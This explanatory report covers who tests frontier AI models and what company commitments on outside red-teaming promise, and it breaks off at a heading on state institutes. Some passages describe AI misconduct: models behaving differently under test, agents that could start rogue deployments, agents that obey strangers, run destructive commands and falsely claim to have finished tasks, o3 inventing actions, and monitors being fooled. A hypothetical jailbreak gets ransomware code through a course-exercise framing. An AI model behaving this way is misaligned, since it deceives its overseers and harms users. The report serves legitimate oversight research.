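# Who should test AI models: companies, non-profits and academics in red-teaming commitments

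## Red-teaming, evaluation and audit, and the parties who carry them out

AI red-teaming is the practice of attacking an AI model, or the safeguards around it, to find weaknesses before other people do. It is one of several kinds of test that developers (the companies that build the models) and outsiders run on systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, before and after release. Testers look for dangerous abilities, such as skill at hacking or knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon, and for bad conduct, such as lying or doing things nobody asked for. Since 2023, when leading companies made commitments at the White House, developers have repeatedly promised to let outsiders take part. Most of these promises are not backed by law. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers usually grant access to non-public information through one-off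 contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that they have a large say in when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether it is published.

### Three ways of checking a model

Suppose a company sells a chatbot named Heron. The company states on its website that Heron's safeguard blocks 99 per cent of requests for help writing ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. A red team, an evaluator and an auditor would each do something different with that statement.

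The red team tries to break the safeguard. Red-teaming came to AI through cybersecurity, and *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) describes its core as testing a system "by methodically probing it as an adversary would". *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) quotes the definition in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded: "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The order added that this work often takes place in collaboration with the developers. In Heron's case, two testers spend a week posing as criminals. On the fourth day, one of them presents her request as a half-finished exercise from a security course, and Heron completes the code. The team now has one prompt that works, but does not know how often it works or how many others like it exist.

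An evaluation is a structured measurement of what a model can do or tends to do. The evaluator wraps the red team's prompt around 500 ransomware requests and has specialists judge the answers. Heron produces usable code in 70 cases, or 14 per cent. Without the prompt, the same requests succeed 4 times, or 0.8 per cent. Other types include capability evaluations, which score a model's performance on set tasks, propensity evaluations, which estimate how likely it is to behave in a certain way, and human uplift studies, which compare people who have the model's help with people who have, say, only an internet search.

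An audit checks a developer's claims or practices against a stated standard and reaches a conclusion that others can rely on. Heron's auditor asks for the records behind the 99 per cent figure. She learns that the company's staff used only plainly worded requests and tested a checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training) five weeks older than the version on sale. She also finds that the edition for business customers runs without the safeguard. She concludes that the claim is true for plain requests to the public chatbot and false for the business edition. Neither the red team's prompt nor the evaluator's 14 per cent could have established this, because the fault was in what the company had said about its products.

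Usage is looser than these definitions. Brundage and colleagues count almost any measurement or analysis of a model, or of the organisation that runs it, as evaluation, while the ISO standards that *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) summarises keep "audit" for processes and "evaluation" for products. The most harmful confusion is between red-teaming and auditing. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) cites a warning from Wood and Duggan, two writers on red teams, that red-teaming "is not an audit", and that people who treat it as one may end up sharing less about possible vulnerabilities. This is plausible, because a company that expects a verdict has a reason to hide its weak points. The same paper lists questions to ask about any red-teaming exercise, including which version of the system the team attacked, what kind of attacker it imitated and what would have counted as success, none of which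 can be answered from a bare statement that "experts red-teamed the model".

### What a clean result is worth

If a tester gets Heron to write ransomware, that proves the safeguard can fail, whatever the tester's credentials. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that the safeguard works, because the tester may have missed a weakness.

How much a clean test result lowers the chance of a weakness depends on the tester. If p is the chance, before the test, that a given weakness exists, and d is the chance that the tester would find it if it existed, then the chance that it exists despite a clean result is p(1 − d) / (1 − pd). When p is 0.5, a clean result lowers the chance to about 9 per cent if the tester would find the weakness nine times in ten, but only to about 44 per cent if the tester would find it two times in ten.

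More trials help only up to a point. If an evaluator sends Heron 300 harmful requests and all of them are blocked, she can be about 95 per cent confident that the true success rate is below 1 per cent. But a safeguard that fails once in a thousand attempts would pass the same test about three times in four, and would fail about a thousand times in a million attempts. The calculation also covers only the kind of request she sampled, and a real attacker looks for other kinds.

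So the value of a clean result depends on d, and d depends on the tester's skill, time and freedom. Part of the skill is elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability in a test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, published guidance on elicitation for outside evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). A prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another, and a model that refuses a question can score as if it did not know the answer. Evaluators who skip this work may underestimate what the model can do. The network also warns of the opposite error, tuning methods so closely to one test that the score misleads.

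Evaluators often have too little time to test a model. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes how SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed on five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its public release but received four, and narrowed its assessment to fit. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, gives 20 business days or more as the time an independent evaluation often needs. A clean result from four days of testing would still be useful, but much less so than one from twenty. Restricting testers to an agreed list of attacks also makes a clean result less useful, because they learn nothing about how the model responds to other attacks.

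Models increasingly recognise test conditions, a newer difficulty even for skilled testers with plenty of time. Evaluators told NPR they worry about models that change their behaviour to pass. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, said it is very hard to make sure that results are of much use beyond the test's particular settings.

Auditors face the same asymmetry. A single false statement proves that a company's files are inaccurate, but an auditor who finds none must still ask whether the company has shown her everything. Brundage and colleagues call this the "completeness problem".

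### First, second and third parties

In first-party testing, the developer's own staff do the work. In second-party testing, the developer hires an outside party, such as a consultancy or specialist firm. Third-party testers are people or organizations the developer neither employs nor hires, such as university groups, regulators, journalists or non-profits.

Writers on auditing define "second-party", "third-party" and "external" differently. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) uses "second-party" for contractors, including the big accounting firms, and "third-party" for auditors who have no contract with the developer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls an auditor "external" if the company hires them and "third-party" if it does not. *Pragmatic auditing* extends "second-party" to a different team in the same company. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) points out that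 some people would call a consultant paid by the company a third party, although the pay may be a reason not to count the work as external oversight.

AI developers' use of the term "third-party" is among the broadest. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists three purposes of third-party assessment in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). Assessors may confirm the developer's results by repeating or reviewing its tests, examine the same safety claims using their own methods, or supply expertise and staff that the developer lacks. Supplying expertise and staff can improve a company's testing, but it does not give the public a separate opinion on the result. So when a company announces that third parties tested its model, readers cannot tell from that alone whether the company paid them or what it asked them to do.

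Few people want to end first-party testing. The Forum argues that outside assessment can complement internal work but not replace it, because internal teams know their systems in depth. *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, similarly recommends a mix of the two. But relying on insiders alone is risky, partly because they miss things. *FLARE-AI* (2026), by Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, notes that developers cannot find every critical flaw themselves, especially when customers use a system in settings its makers never considered. Safety teams can also come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early so that a product can launch on time, according to Brundage and colleagues. Rumman Chowdhury, who then headed the testing non-profit Humane Intelligence, said at a workshop reported in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening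 AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

### Outside, non-profit and independent

In November 2026 OpenAI announced that four research organisations would assess its internal models and safeguards. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams and chooses which employees they may speak to. Nobody disputed that the four organisations were outside OpenAI, but the article questioned whether they were independent of it. Non-profit status is a third property that is often confused with these two.

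A tester counts as outside if the developer does not employ the people who do the testing. It is a non-profit if its legal form bars it from paying out its surplus to owners. It is independent if the developer cannot use pay, selection, scope or publication to steer the result. A tester can have any one of these properties without the other two, as three versions of Heron's story show.

- **Outside only.** Heron's maker hires a commercial consultancy, picks the individual consultants, hands them a list of permitted tests and reserves the right to strike passages from their report.
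- **Non-profit only.** A charitable foundation builds Heron. Its own employees do the red-teaming, and they answer to the manager who is responsible for the launch date.
- **Independent only.** Heron's maker is an ordinary commercial company, but a statute obliges it to keep a safety inspector on its staff. A public authority appoints her, fixes her salary and alone can dismiss her. She chooses her own tests and publishes what she finds.

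The inspector is the least familiar of the three roles. The closest equivalent in existing companies is the internal audit department. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) assigns this department the task of "independent assurance", which means checking the work of other departments and reporting shortcomings to the governing body. The department can be independent of the engineers whose work it examines, but not of the company, which pays its salaries. Employment gives a company so much influence in practice that a fully independent evaluator has to be outside the developer as well as free from its direction.

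Real organisations rarely fit neatly into one category. METR, a non-profit that tests for dangerous capabilities, said in one of its reports that it takes no payment from AI companies beyond free use of their products. It also acknowledged that this free use and its work on unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Accenture, a for-profit consulting firm whose staff Anthropic has agreed to admit as evaluators, also works with Anthropic to promote business use of its AI tools. These ties don't show that a finding is wrong, but a reader would want to know about them before deciding how far to trust a report of no problems.

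### The two questions in dispute

People disagree about whether voluntary commitments leave too much to the companies. When the NTIA asked for public comments on AI accountability, many respondents wanted mandatory checks, while others thought voluntary commitments were enough. Among developers, Anthropic recommended mandatory adversarial testing before release, while OpenAI favoured voluntary commitments on matters such as pre-release testing.

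A law that merely ordered "independent testing" would still leave open what access, time, money and publication rights such testing requires in practice. The November agreements show how far apart the answers are. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had spoken in September of "employee-like access" for evaluators. According to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, found that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

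## What companies have promised about outside testing, and how far they have kept it

AI companies had been promising outside testing for more than three years by the time of the November 2026 agreements. Sixteen companies signed commitments at the White House in 2023 and 2024, many of them signed another set at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and six signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Canada also has a voluntary code. All of these texts mention outside testers or auditors, but the companies still make most of the practical decisions about them.

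### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, agreed to the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. Eight more signed in September, when the administration issued a slightly different version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*. Apple joined in July 2024 and brought the total to sixteen, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

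The first of the eight commitments covers "internal and external red-teaming". Companies promised a detailed red-teaming regime for each major public release, "including drawing on independent domain experts". They also promised to give significant attention to certain risks: biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, the effects of connecting models to tools and physical systems, models that copy themselves, and societal harms such as bias.

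Neither version defines "independent", and the company designs the regime and chooses the experts. The maker of Heron, the imaginary chatbot, could keep this promise by hiring a university biologist for two days, choosing her questions and filing away her notes. People would ordinarily call her independent because she has another employer, but the company controls her pay, her selection, the scope of her work and whether anyone else reads it. Neither version sets a minimum for experts' time or access. The clause applies to public releases, so it doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally.

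The two versions also differ on which models they cover. The July commitments apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and list GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, the commitments cover nearly every leading model released since then. If it means the date of each release, a company whose models are always slightly behind the leader's never has to red-team any of them. The September version sets the threshold at the company's own most advanced model instead.

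Suppose the best model on the market scores 100 for overall ability and Heron scores 70. Heron's maker then releases Heron 2, which scores 90. Heron 2 is out of scope under the July wording if the frontier moves with new releases, because 90 is below 100. It is in scope under the September wording, because 90 is above 70. The company then releases a specialised model for biologists that scores only 60 overall but is better at designing viruses than any other available model. Both versions compare models by overall power, so both leave this model out, even though it is the release an outside biologist most needs to test.

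The September version also adds some qualifications. Companies need to attend to the listed risks only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and the passage on the value of red-teaming now refers to privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations. The first qualification is reasonable, since a company that makes an image generator has little reason to test whether the model can copy itself, but it leaves the company to decide what is relevant.

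The promises on publication are firmer. Companies committed to publishing a report for every significant new model in scope, including "the results of adversarial testing conducted to evaluate the model's fitness for deployment". They may leave out evaluations of dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to disclose. But the company writes the report, and the outside experts get no right to publish their own. Neither version prevents a company from releasing a model that did badly in its tests. The administration called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" in its introduction to the July text.

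The fourth commitment covers flaws outsiders find after release. Companies promised either to set up bounties, contests or prizes for people who responsibly disclose weaknesses, or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programmes, which pay people for reporting security flaws. This could let testers select themselves, but a company can still choose them, as Anthropic did with an invitation-only bounty programme for safety problems.

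### Canada, Seoul and the 2026 Accord

Canada's voluntary code of conduct for advanced generative AI, published in September 2023, lists third-party audits before release among the lines of defence developers should use. This is a more demanding promise than red-teaming, but the code does not name a standard for these audits, so two auditors could check quite different things at the same company.

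The Seoul commitments followed in May 2024, when the UK government published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The government had added more companies to the list of signatories by February 2025. Signatories agreed to publish a safety framework, a policy for identifying, measuring and limiting severe risks from their models. They also agreed to internal and external red-teaming for "severe and novel threats" and to incentives for outsiders who report flaws.

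Under the text reproduced in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, companies should consider results from their own tests and from tests by outsiders "as appropriate". Examples of these outsiders include "independent third-party evaluators", home governments, and other bodies those governments consider suitable. A company therefore promises to take outside results into account where it considers this appropriate, which is a weaker commitment than promising to commission or allow an outside evaluation. However, this is the only one of these texts that gives governments any part in naming the testers.

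Under the eighth and last commitment, companies are to explain how, if at all, they involve governments, civil society, academics and the public in assessing the risks of their models, the adequacy of their frameworks and their adherence to those frameworks. Because of the words "if at all", a company that involves no outsiders can keep this promise by saying so, which would at least inform the public.

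The Seoul commitments were stronger than the White House ones on timing and consequences. Companies agreed to assess risks before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds, and a bad result from an outside evaluator has no effect unless the company accepts that it shows the model's risks have crossed one.

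On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page AI accord. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four "layers of controls and audits". Each company will have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the other three. The outside auditor or evaluator will assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".

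Those last three words matter because the company decides what is intended. Heron's filter, for example, stopped plainly worded requests for ransomware but not one disguised as a security exercise. If the company designed the filter only for plain requests, an auditor could truthfully report that it operates as intended. An evaluator who asked whether Heron helps criminals would reach a different answer. The accord would allow either kind of assessment, and the company chooses between them.

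Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not create a common auditor appointed by the government or prescribe a testing method. Instead, the signatories will meet to agree on standards among themselves. The clause on outside assessment does not mention access, although OpenAI's chief executive had promised evaluators "employee-like access" that same month. But the accord is the first of these texts to require that an outsider's findings go to someone other than the managers responsible for the model. The board committee must also ensure that the company fixes any problems. The public has no right to see the findings.

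The table compares the four sets of promises. "Not specified" means in practice that the company decides.

| Text | Who picks the tester | Who sets the scope | Who sees the result | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Not specified | The company, with a list of risks to consider | The public, through the company's own report | Not specified |
| Canada's code, 2023 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
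| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Not specified, though governments may suggest bodies | The company | Not specified for individual tests; the company explains outsiders' role in general | No development or deployment if the company cannot keep risks below its own thresholds |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Not specified | The company's own controls are the subject | An independent committee of the company's board | The committee ensures that the company fixes the problems found |

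### What the companies disclosed about the 2023 promises

Early evidence suggested that companies could be slow to provide the access they had promised. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four had not yet given the agreed access to the UK's AI Safety Institute, the state body set up to do this testing. The responsible government department told Computer Weekly that the new agreements "speak for themselves" when asked whether voluntary commitments were enough (*AI Seoul Summit*, 2024).

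The most detailed check of the White House commitments is the study by Wang and colleagues. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording, and searched for documents that each of the sixteen companies had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point only if its own documents showed that the answer was yes, so news reports, leaks and outside analyses did not count. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 363 (about 76 per cent), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

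The average company scored 53.3 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 per cent and Apple last with 13.3. An average that gives each of the eight commitments equal weight is slightly lower, at 49 per cent. On red-teaming the companies averaged 35 per cent, and on third-party reporting 34 per cent. (For the security of model weights the paper contains two averages, 17 and 22.9 per cent, apparently because it counts Palantir as zero in one place and as 100 per cent in another. The scores for outside testing do not have this problem.)

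The averages for red-teaming and third-party reporting combine several questions, and the separate answers are more informative:

| What the company's documents had to show | Companies that got the point, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Internal red-teaming | 7 |
| External red-teaming | 8 |
| Red-teaming of all the risks listed in the commitment | 2 |
| Bounties, contests or prizes for finding weaknesses | 4 |
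| AI systems included in an existing bug bounty programme | 7 |
| Published results of adversarial testing | 5 |

Half the companies disclosed some external red-teaming, which is better than the average of 35 per cent suggests. The average is low largely because only OpenAI and Anthropic showed they had covered every listed risk. Amazon, for example, described tests for safety, security, privacy and fairness, but the researchers found no sign that it had tested for self-replication.

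The figure for third-party reporting is arguably too low. The White House text lets a company either set up bounties or add AI to an existing programme. The study scores these as two separate questions, so a company that did what it promised could score 50 per cent. If either is enough, eight of the sixteen companies kept the promise. The other eight had disclosed neither. But the researchers were right to be strict about evidence. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme as proof of keeping this commitment, but got no point because it did not say that the programme covered its AI systems.

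### What scoring by disclosure cannot show

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate published evidence. The company may have done the work and kept it private, and for most of the commitments it had never promised to publish anything. Amazon, for example, got no point for external red-teaming, although the study's notes record that it reported using it. The scoring rules required a company to describe what its outside testers did, not just mention them.

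A point can also overstate how much outside testing a company has done. Scale AI and Stability AI each got a point for external red-teaming because they took part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, a public event in August 2023. But the companies had committed to red-teaming every major release in scope, and the study scored Stability AI on Stable Diffusion 3.5, which came out more than a year after the event. Taking part was worthwhile, but it is not evidence that outsiders had tested that model.

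The scores also don't measure quality. A company would earn the same point for two days with one biologist as for three months with a team of twenty, provided it described a structured exercise. The scores don't depend on whether the outsiders could choose their own tests or publish what they found. The study also cannot show whether the commitments changed what companies did. A company that already hired red-teamers before July 2023 would get full credit for continuing. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report about six months after making a commitment, partly so that the public can see what the companies changed because of it.

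The criticism that silence is not failure is weaker for one row of the table, because companies explicitly promised to publish the results of adversarial testing. If a model was in scope, publishing nothing broke the promise. Eleven of the sixteen companies had published no results that satisfied the researchers, though some can argue that their models were out of scope. The study scored Meta on Llama 3.3, which was almost certainly not the most powerful model on the market when it was released in December 2024. If the July wording refers to the frontier at the time of each release, Meta did not have to publish a report on that model. The companies that signed in September 2023 have a weaker excuse, because their promise covered any model that surpassed their own previous best.

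An earlier check relied on the companies' own accounts. A year after the July commitments, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and all except Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, she found evidence of progress on technical measures such as red-teaming and watermarking, but less on information sharing, public reporting and reporting by third parties. The two checks used different evidence but had broadly similar findings, with companies more willing to test their models than to let outsiders see or add to the results.

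The evidence behind the scores also describes companies as they were at the end of 2024, almost two years ago, and several have since released many more models and reports. A company that scored low then may be doing much more now, but that claim would need evidence.

### What the safety frameworks promise

The Seoul commitments produced a different kind of record because they led companies to write down their own rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria. The researchers worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0 per cent for no mention to 100 per cent for an exemplary commitment, and phrases such as "we may consider" earned less than "we will".

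Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. These totals are very low, but the researchers took their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their practices, and they describe the benchmark as aspirational. The scores on particular points are more useful because they show what companies were willing to put in writing about outsiders.

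Two of the criteria concern capability evaluations. "Vetting" means that outsiders review or contribute to the plan for a test, and "replication" means that they repeat the test themselves. In Heron's case, an outside specialist would vet the 500 ransomware requests before the company used them, or replicate the test by running the requests herself. No company scored above 25 per cent on vetting. The highest scores on replication were Anthropic's 50 per cent and OpenAI's 25 per cent, but both companies still decided for themselves whether to involve outsiders.

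Companies promised even less about outside checks on their safeguards. Only OpenAI and G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates, described any process for outsiders to verify that safeguards against misuse work, and both made it optional. Each scored 25 per cent. Ten of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or less on outside replication of safeguard tests. OpenAI said it would work with third parties if it thought this necessary and if "high quality third-party testing is available". That condition may be sensible, because a poor test can give false comfort (see section 1), but it leaves OpenAI to decide whether the available testers are good enough.

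All twelve companies scored zero on a commitment not to interfere with outsiders' findings, because none had promised in its framework that outside evaluators could write their reports independently and without suppression. An evaluator who falls out with a company over an unwelcome finding therefore cannot point to a promise in the framework, though the scores do not mean that any company has suppressed a report. Of all the criteria, this one is closest to independence as defined in section 1, and a company could satisfy it on paper with almost no effort.

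Frameworks had more to offer on audits:

- G42 scored 90 per cent because it committed to annual external audits of its compliance with the framework.
- Anthropic scored 75 per cent for third-party reviews roughly once a year, which it limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".
- OpenAI scored 50 per cent. It required outside validation of its security controls and outside stress tests of its safeguards, but no audit of whether it followed the framework.
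- Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI each scored 10 per cent.

A reviewer working under Anthropic's limit could confirm that the company ran its evaluations on schedule and sent the reports to the right people, but would have no reason to ask whether the evaluations were any good. G42's high score needs some caution because SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. The researchers disclose this and publish the passages behind every score, so readers can judge whether G42 deserved it.

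This study has the opposite weakness to Wang and colleagues' study. It scores what companies promise, so it gives no credit for good practice that is missing from the framework and no penalty for broken promises. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them.

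A ranking also depends heavily on what it counts. The AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, covers much more than frameworks. The edition that Stelling and colleagues discuss has 33 indicators in six domains. It ranks Google DeepMind above Meta, whereas their study puts Meta marginally ahead, by 21 per cent to 20. They explain that Meta's framework contains more explicit commitments, while broader assessments also give credit for safety research and model cards. Neither ranking is wrong, but for someone who wants to know whether outsiders can test a company's models, the scores on that question are more useful than the overall grade.

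### Which promises still stand

The 2023 commitments have no end date, but companies said they intended them to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. They still applied after the Trump administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, because the companies had made them separately. It is less clear whether newer laws have ended them. The European Union and California now have rules that refer to companies' safety frameworks, and a company could argue that these rules have replaced its promise, but nobody has the job of deciding whether that is true.

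Few companies have explained in any detail how they now understand their promises. Wang and colleagues list eight of the sixteen signatories as having published or said something about their conduct under the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. They single out Anthropic for a web page that lists its voluntary commitments and the actions it associates with each. Such a page lets outsiders notice if a company quietly drops a promise, but it does not prove that the company has kept the promises listed. The researchers disagreed with some of the claims other companies made about themselves.

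More of the Seoul signatories have visibly failed to deliver. Twelve companies had published frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues name six that had promised one and not published it: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. This is about as clear as a breach of a voluntary commitment can be, because it is easy to check whether a company has published a document.

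Companies can also publish a framework and then weaken it. In August 2025, xAI removed its draft's specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities from the final version. Grok 4, released the month before, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber evaluations. SaferAI scored a framework that Anthropic replaced in February 2026, so the scores for replication and audits may not reflect Anthropic's current commitments. Stelling and colleagues found that some other revisions had made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification. A company may have good reasons for a change, but without a log of changes, outsiders have to compare the versions line by line to notice it.

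Six companies signed the 2026 Accord, fewer than signed either the White House or the Seoul commitments. Amazon and Microsoft signed both earlier sets but not the accord. The accord is voluntary, and President Trump described the approach as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). But its signatories agreed that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

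In June 2026 the president ordered another arrangement, a voluntary system under which the government would examine frontier models before their release. Leading AI companies met officials at the White House in early August to clear up confusion about how the government would regulate such models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported that the government was not making the rules public. Unless it publishes them, outsiders cannot score companies against them the way researchers scored companies against the 2023 commitments.

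## Who tests from outside: non-profits, universities, state institutes and for-profit firms

Companies that promise outside testing have few testers to choose from. Andrew Freedman, who heads the policy non-profit Fathom, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. They include charities, university groups, government bodies and businesses that sell testing. A tester's legal form affects how much money it has, which models it can access and who can stop its work.

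### Non-profits

The best-known non-profit tester is METR, an American charity that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves). Its funding comes from donations and a small contract with the European Union's AI Office, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026).

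METR's money has grown much faster than its staff. METR's *Updates* page records commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which CNBC compares with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. The comparison is a little unfair because donors may spread a commitment over several years. METR's own plans are a better guide. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR said that each of its three main lines of work could make good use of about $5 million in 2026. The new commitments would fund all three at that level for more than four years.

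A non-profit funded by donors can study a question that no single developer would pay it to answer. For example, METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, examined whether the AI agents that companies use internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without any human's knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how their staff used them.

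For its *Progress Report* (2026), METR tested models' ability with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. It assessed motive by collecting incidents from public reports, the companies' private disclosures and cheating in its own tests. It also examined the companies' monitoring, and one of its researchers spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat the software that monitors the company's agents. The researcher could disable or fool the software with modest effort, but would have been caught almost at once if it had also covered their notes, as it can cover a model's written reasoning.

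METR concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected the situation to become less reassuring within months. The report is valuable partly because it covers four competitors. A developer can run similar tests on its own agents, but its rivals are unlikely to give it access to theirs.

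METR still needed the four companies to agree. Each received a private report and could approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public one, although METR (2026) says they had no editorial control. That seems a reasonable condition for seeing four companies' secrets, but readers cannot know what was left out.

This dependence on permission is the main weakness of non-profit testers, and more donations would not remove it. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another group that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. Small organisations also find it hard to protect what companies show them. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. The other involved systematic probing of METR's public-facing systems. METR believes no sensitive information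 was reached in either incident, but a developer could cite them as a reason to share less.

Transluce, a non-profit that launched in October 2024, builds testing tools and does some testing itself. In an appeal to donors, it set a fundraising target of $11 million for the year and said that earned revenue made up about 20 per cent of its funding. More than 25 organisations, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, METR, Redwood Research and university groups, have used Docent, its tool for searching long records of what agents did. When Transluce tested OpenAI's o3 model before release, it found that o3 persistently made up actions it claimed to have taken for users. A test of dangerous abilities would probably have missed this honesty problem.

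Redwood Research works on the narrower problem of how a company can stay in control of a model that may be working against it. In October 2026, METR published the results of a joint exercise in which one METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. This small team found several new vulnerabilities but could not establish how many remained.

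Other non-profits have budgets in the same range. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that FAR.AI, a safety research group, received commitments of more than $30 million in 2025. These are large sums for charities, but Meta and Google each spend more on AI infrastructure in a day than METR raised in six months.

### Universities

A university is usually a public body or a charity, and its testers are typically a professor, a few doctoral students and interested colleagues. Each project has its own grants, so there is no single budget to report. Universities have experts in many subjects. A developer that wants to know whether its chatbot gives bad legal advice in Portuguese, or encourages eating disorders, can find an academic who has studied the subject for twenty years. Academics also expect to publish, and a developer has no contract to stop them unless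 it has hired them or given them confidential material.

The best-known attempt to involve a broad range of testers took place outside universities, at the DEF CON 31 hacking conference in Las Vegas in August 2023. AI Village, Humane Intelligence and SeedAI invited anyone at the conference to attack language models from eight organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Community college students took part alongside professional hackers. Each participant had 50 minutes at a laptop and a list of challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number or to state something false, which one student did by persuading a model to agree that 9 + 10 = 21.

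*Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge* (2024) reports 2,244 participants and more than 17,000 conversations. If each participant took one turn, they spent about 1,870 hours on the models in total, roughly what one full-time tester works in a year. The crowd would have thought of many more kinds of attack than that one tester, but no participant had time to learn how a model tends to respond, which is how the red-teamer in section 1 broke Heron's safeguard on her fourth day. The event was good at finding common faults quickly but could reveal little about rare or difficult ones. The companies had also agreed to take part, and the public could already use the models.

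Recent academic work tests in more depth with far fewer people. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise led from Northeastern University in Boston, in which twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with AI agents, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as attackers. The agents had email accounts, a chat server, file storage, lasting memory and the ability to run commands on a computer. The paper details eleven cases, including some where agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information or ran destructive commands. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the computer showed that it had not.

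The study was exploratory and gives no failure rates, so it cannot show that one model is safer than another. It does show problems that arise when several people and agents share a system over days, which a test with a single question and answer would miss. The researchers could also choose the set-up and publish the embarrassing details without the model developers' approval.

Academics usually get access to a model when the public does. By then the developer has already decided to release it, so their findings can only influence a fix or the next version. They also lack computing power. If one long run of an agent costs $50, a test with 5,000 runs would cost $250,000. That is enough to support a doctoral student for several years, and a professor might reasonably prefer to fund the student. Some academics have responded by starting organisations outside the university. Jacob Steinhardt,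 who leads a research group at Berkeley, is also chief executive of Transluce, where he can raise more money for computing and infrastructure than most academic labs could.

### State institutes

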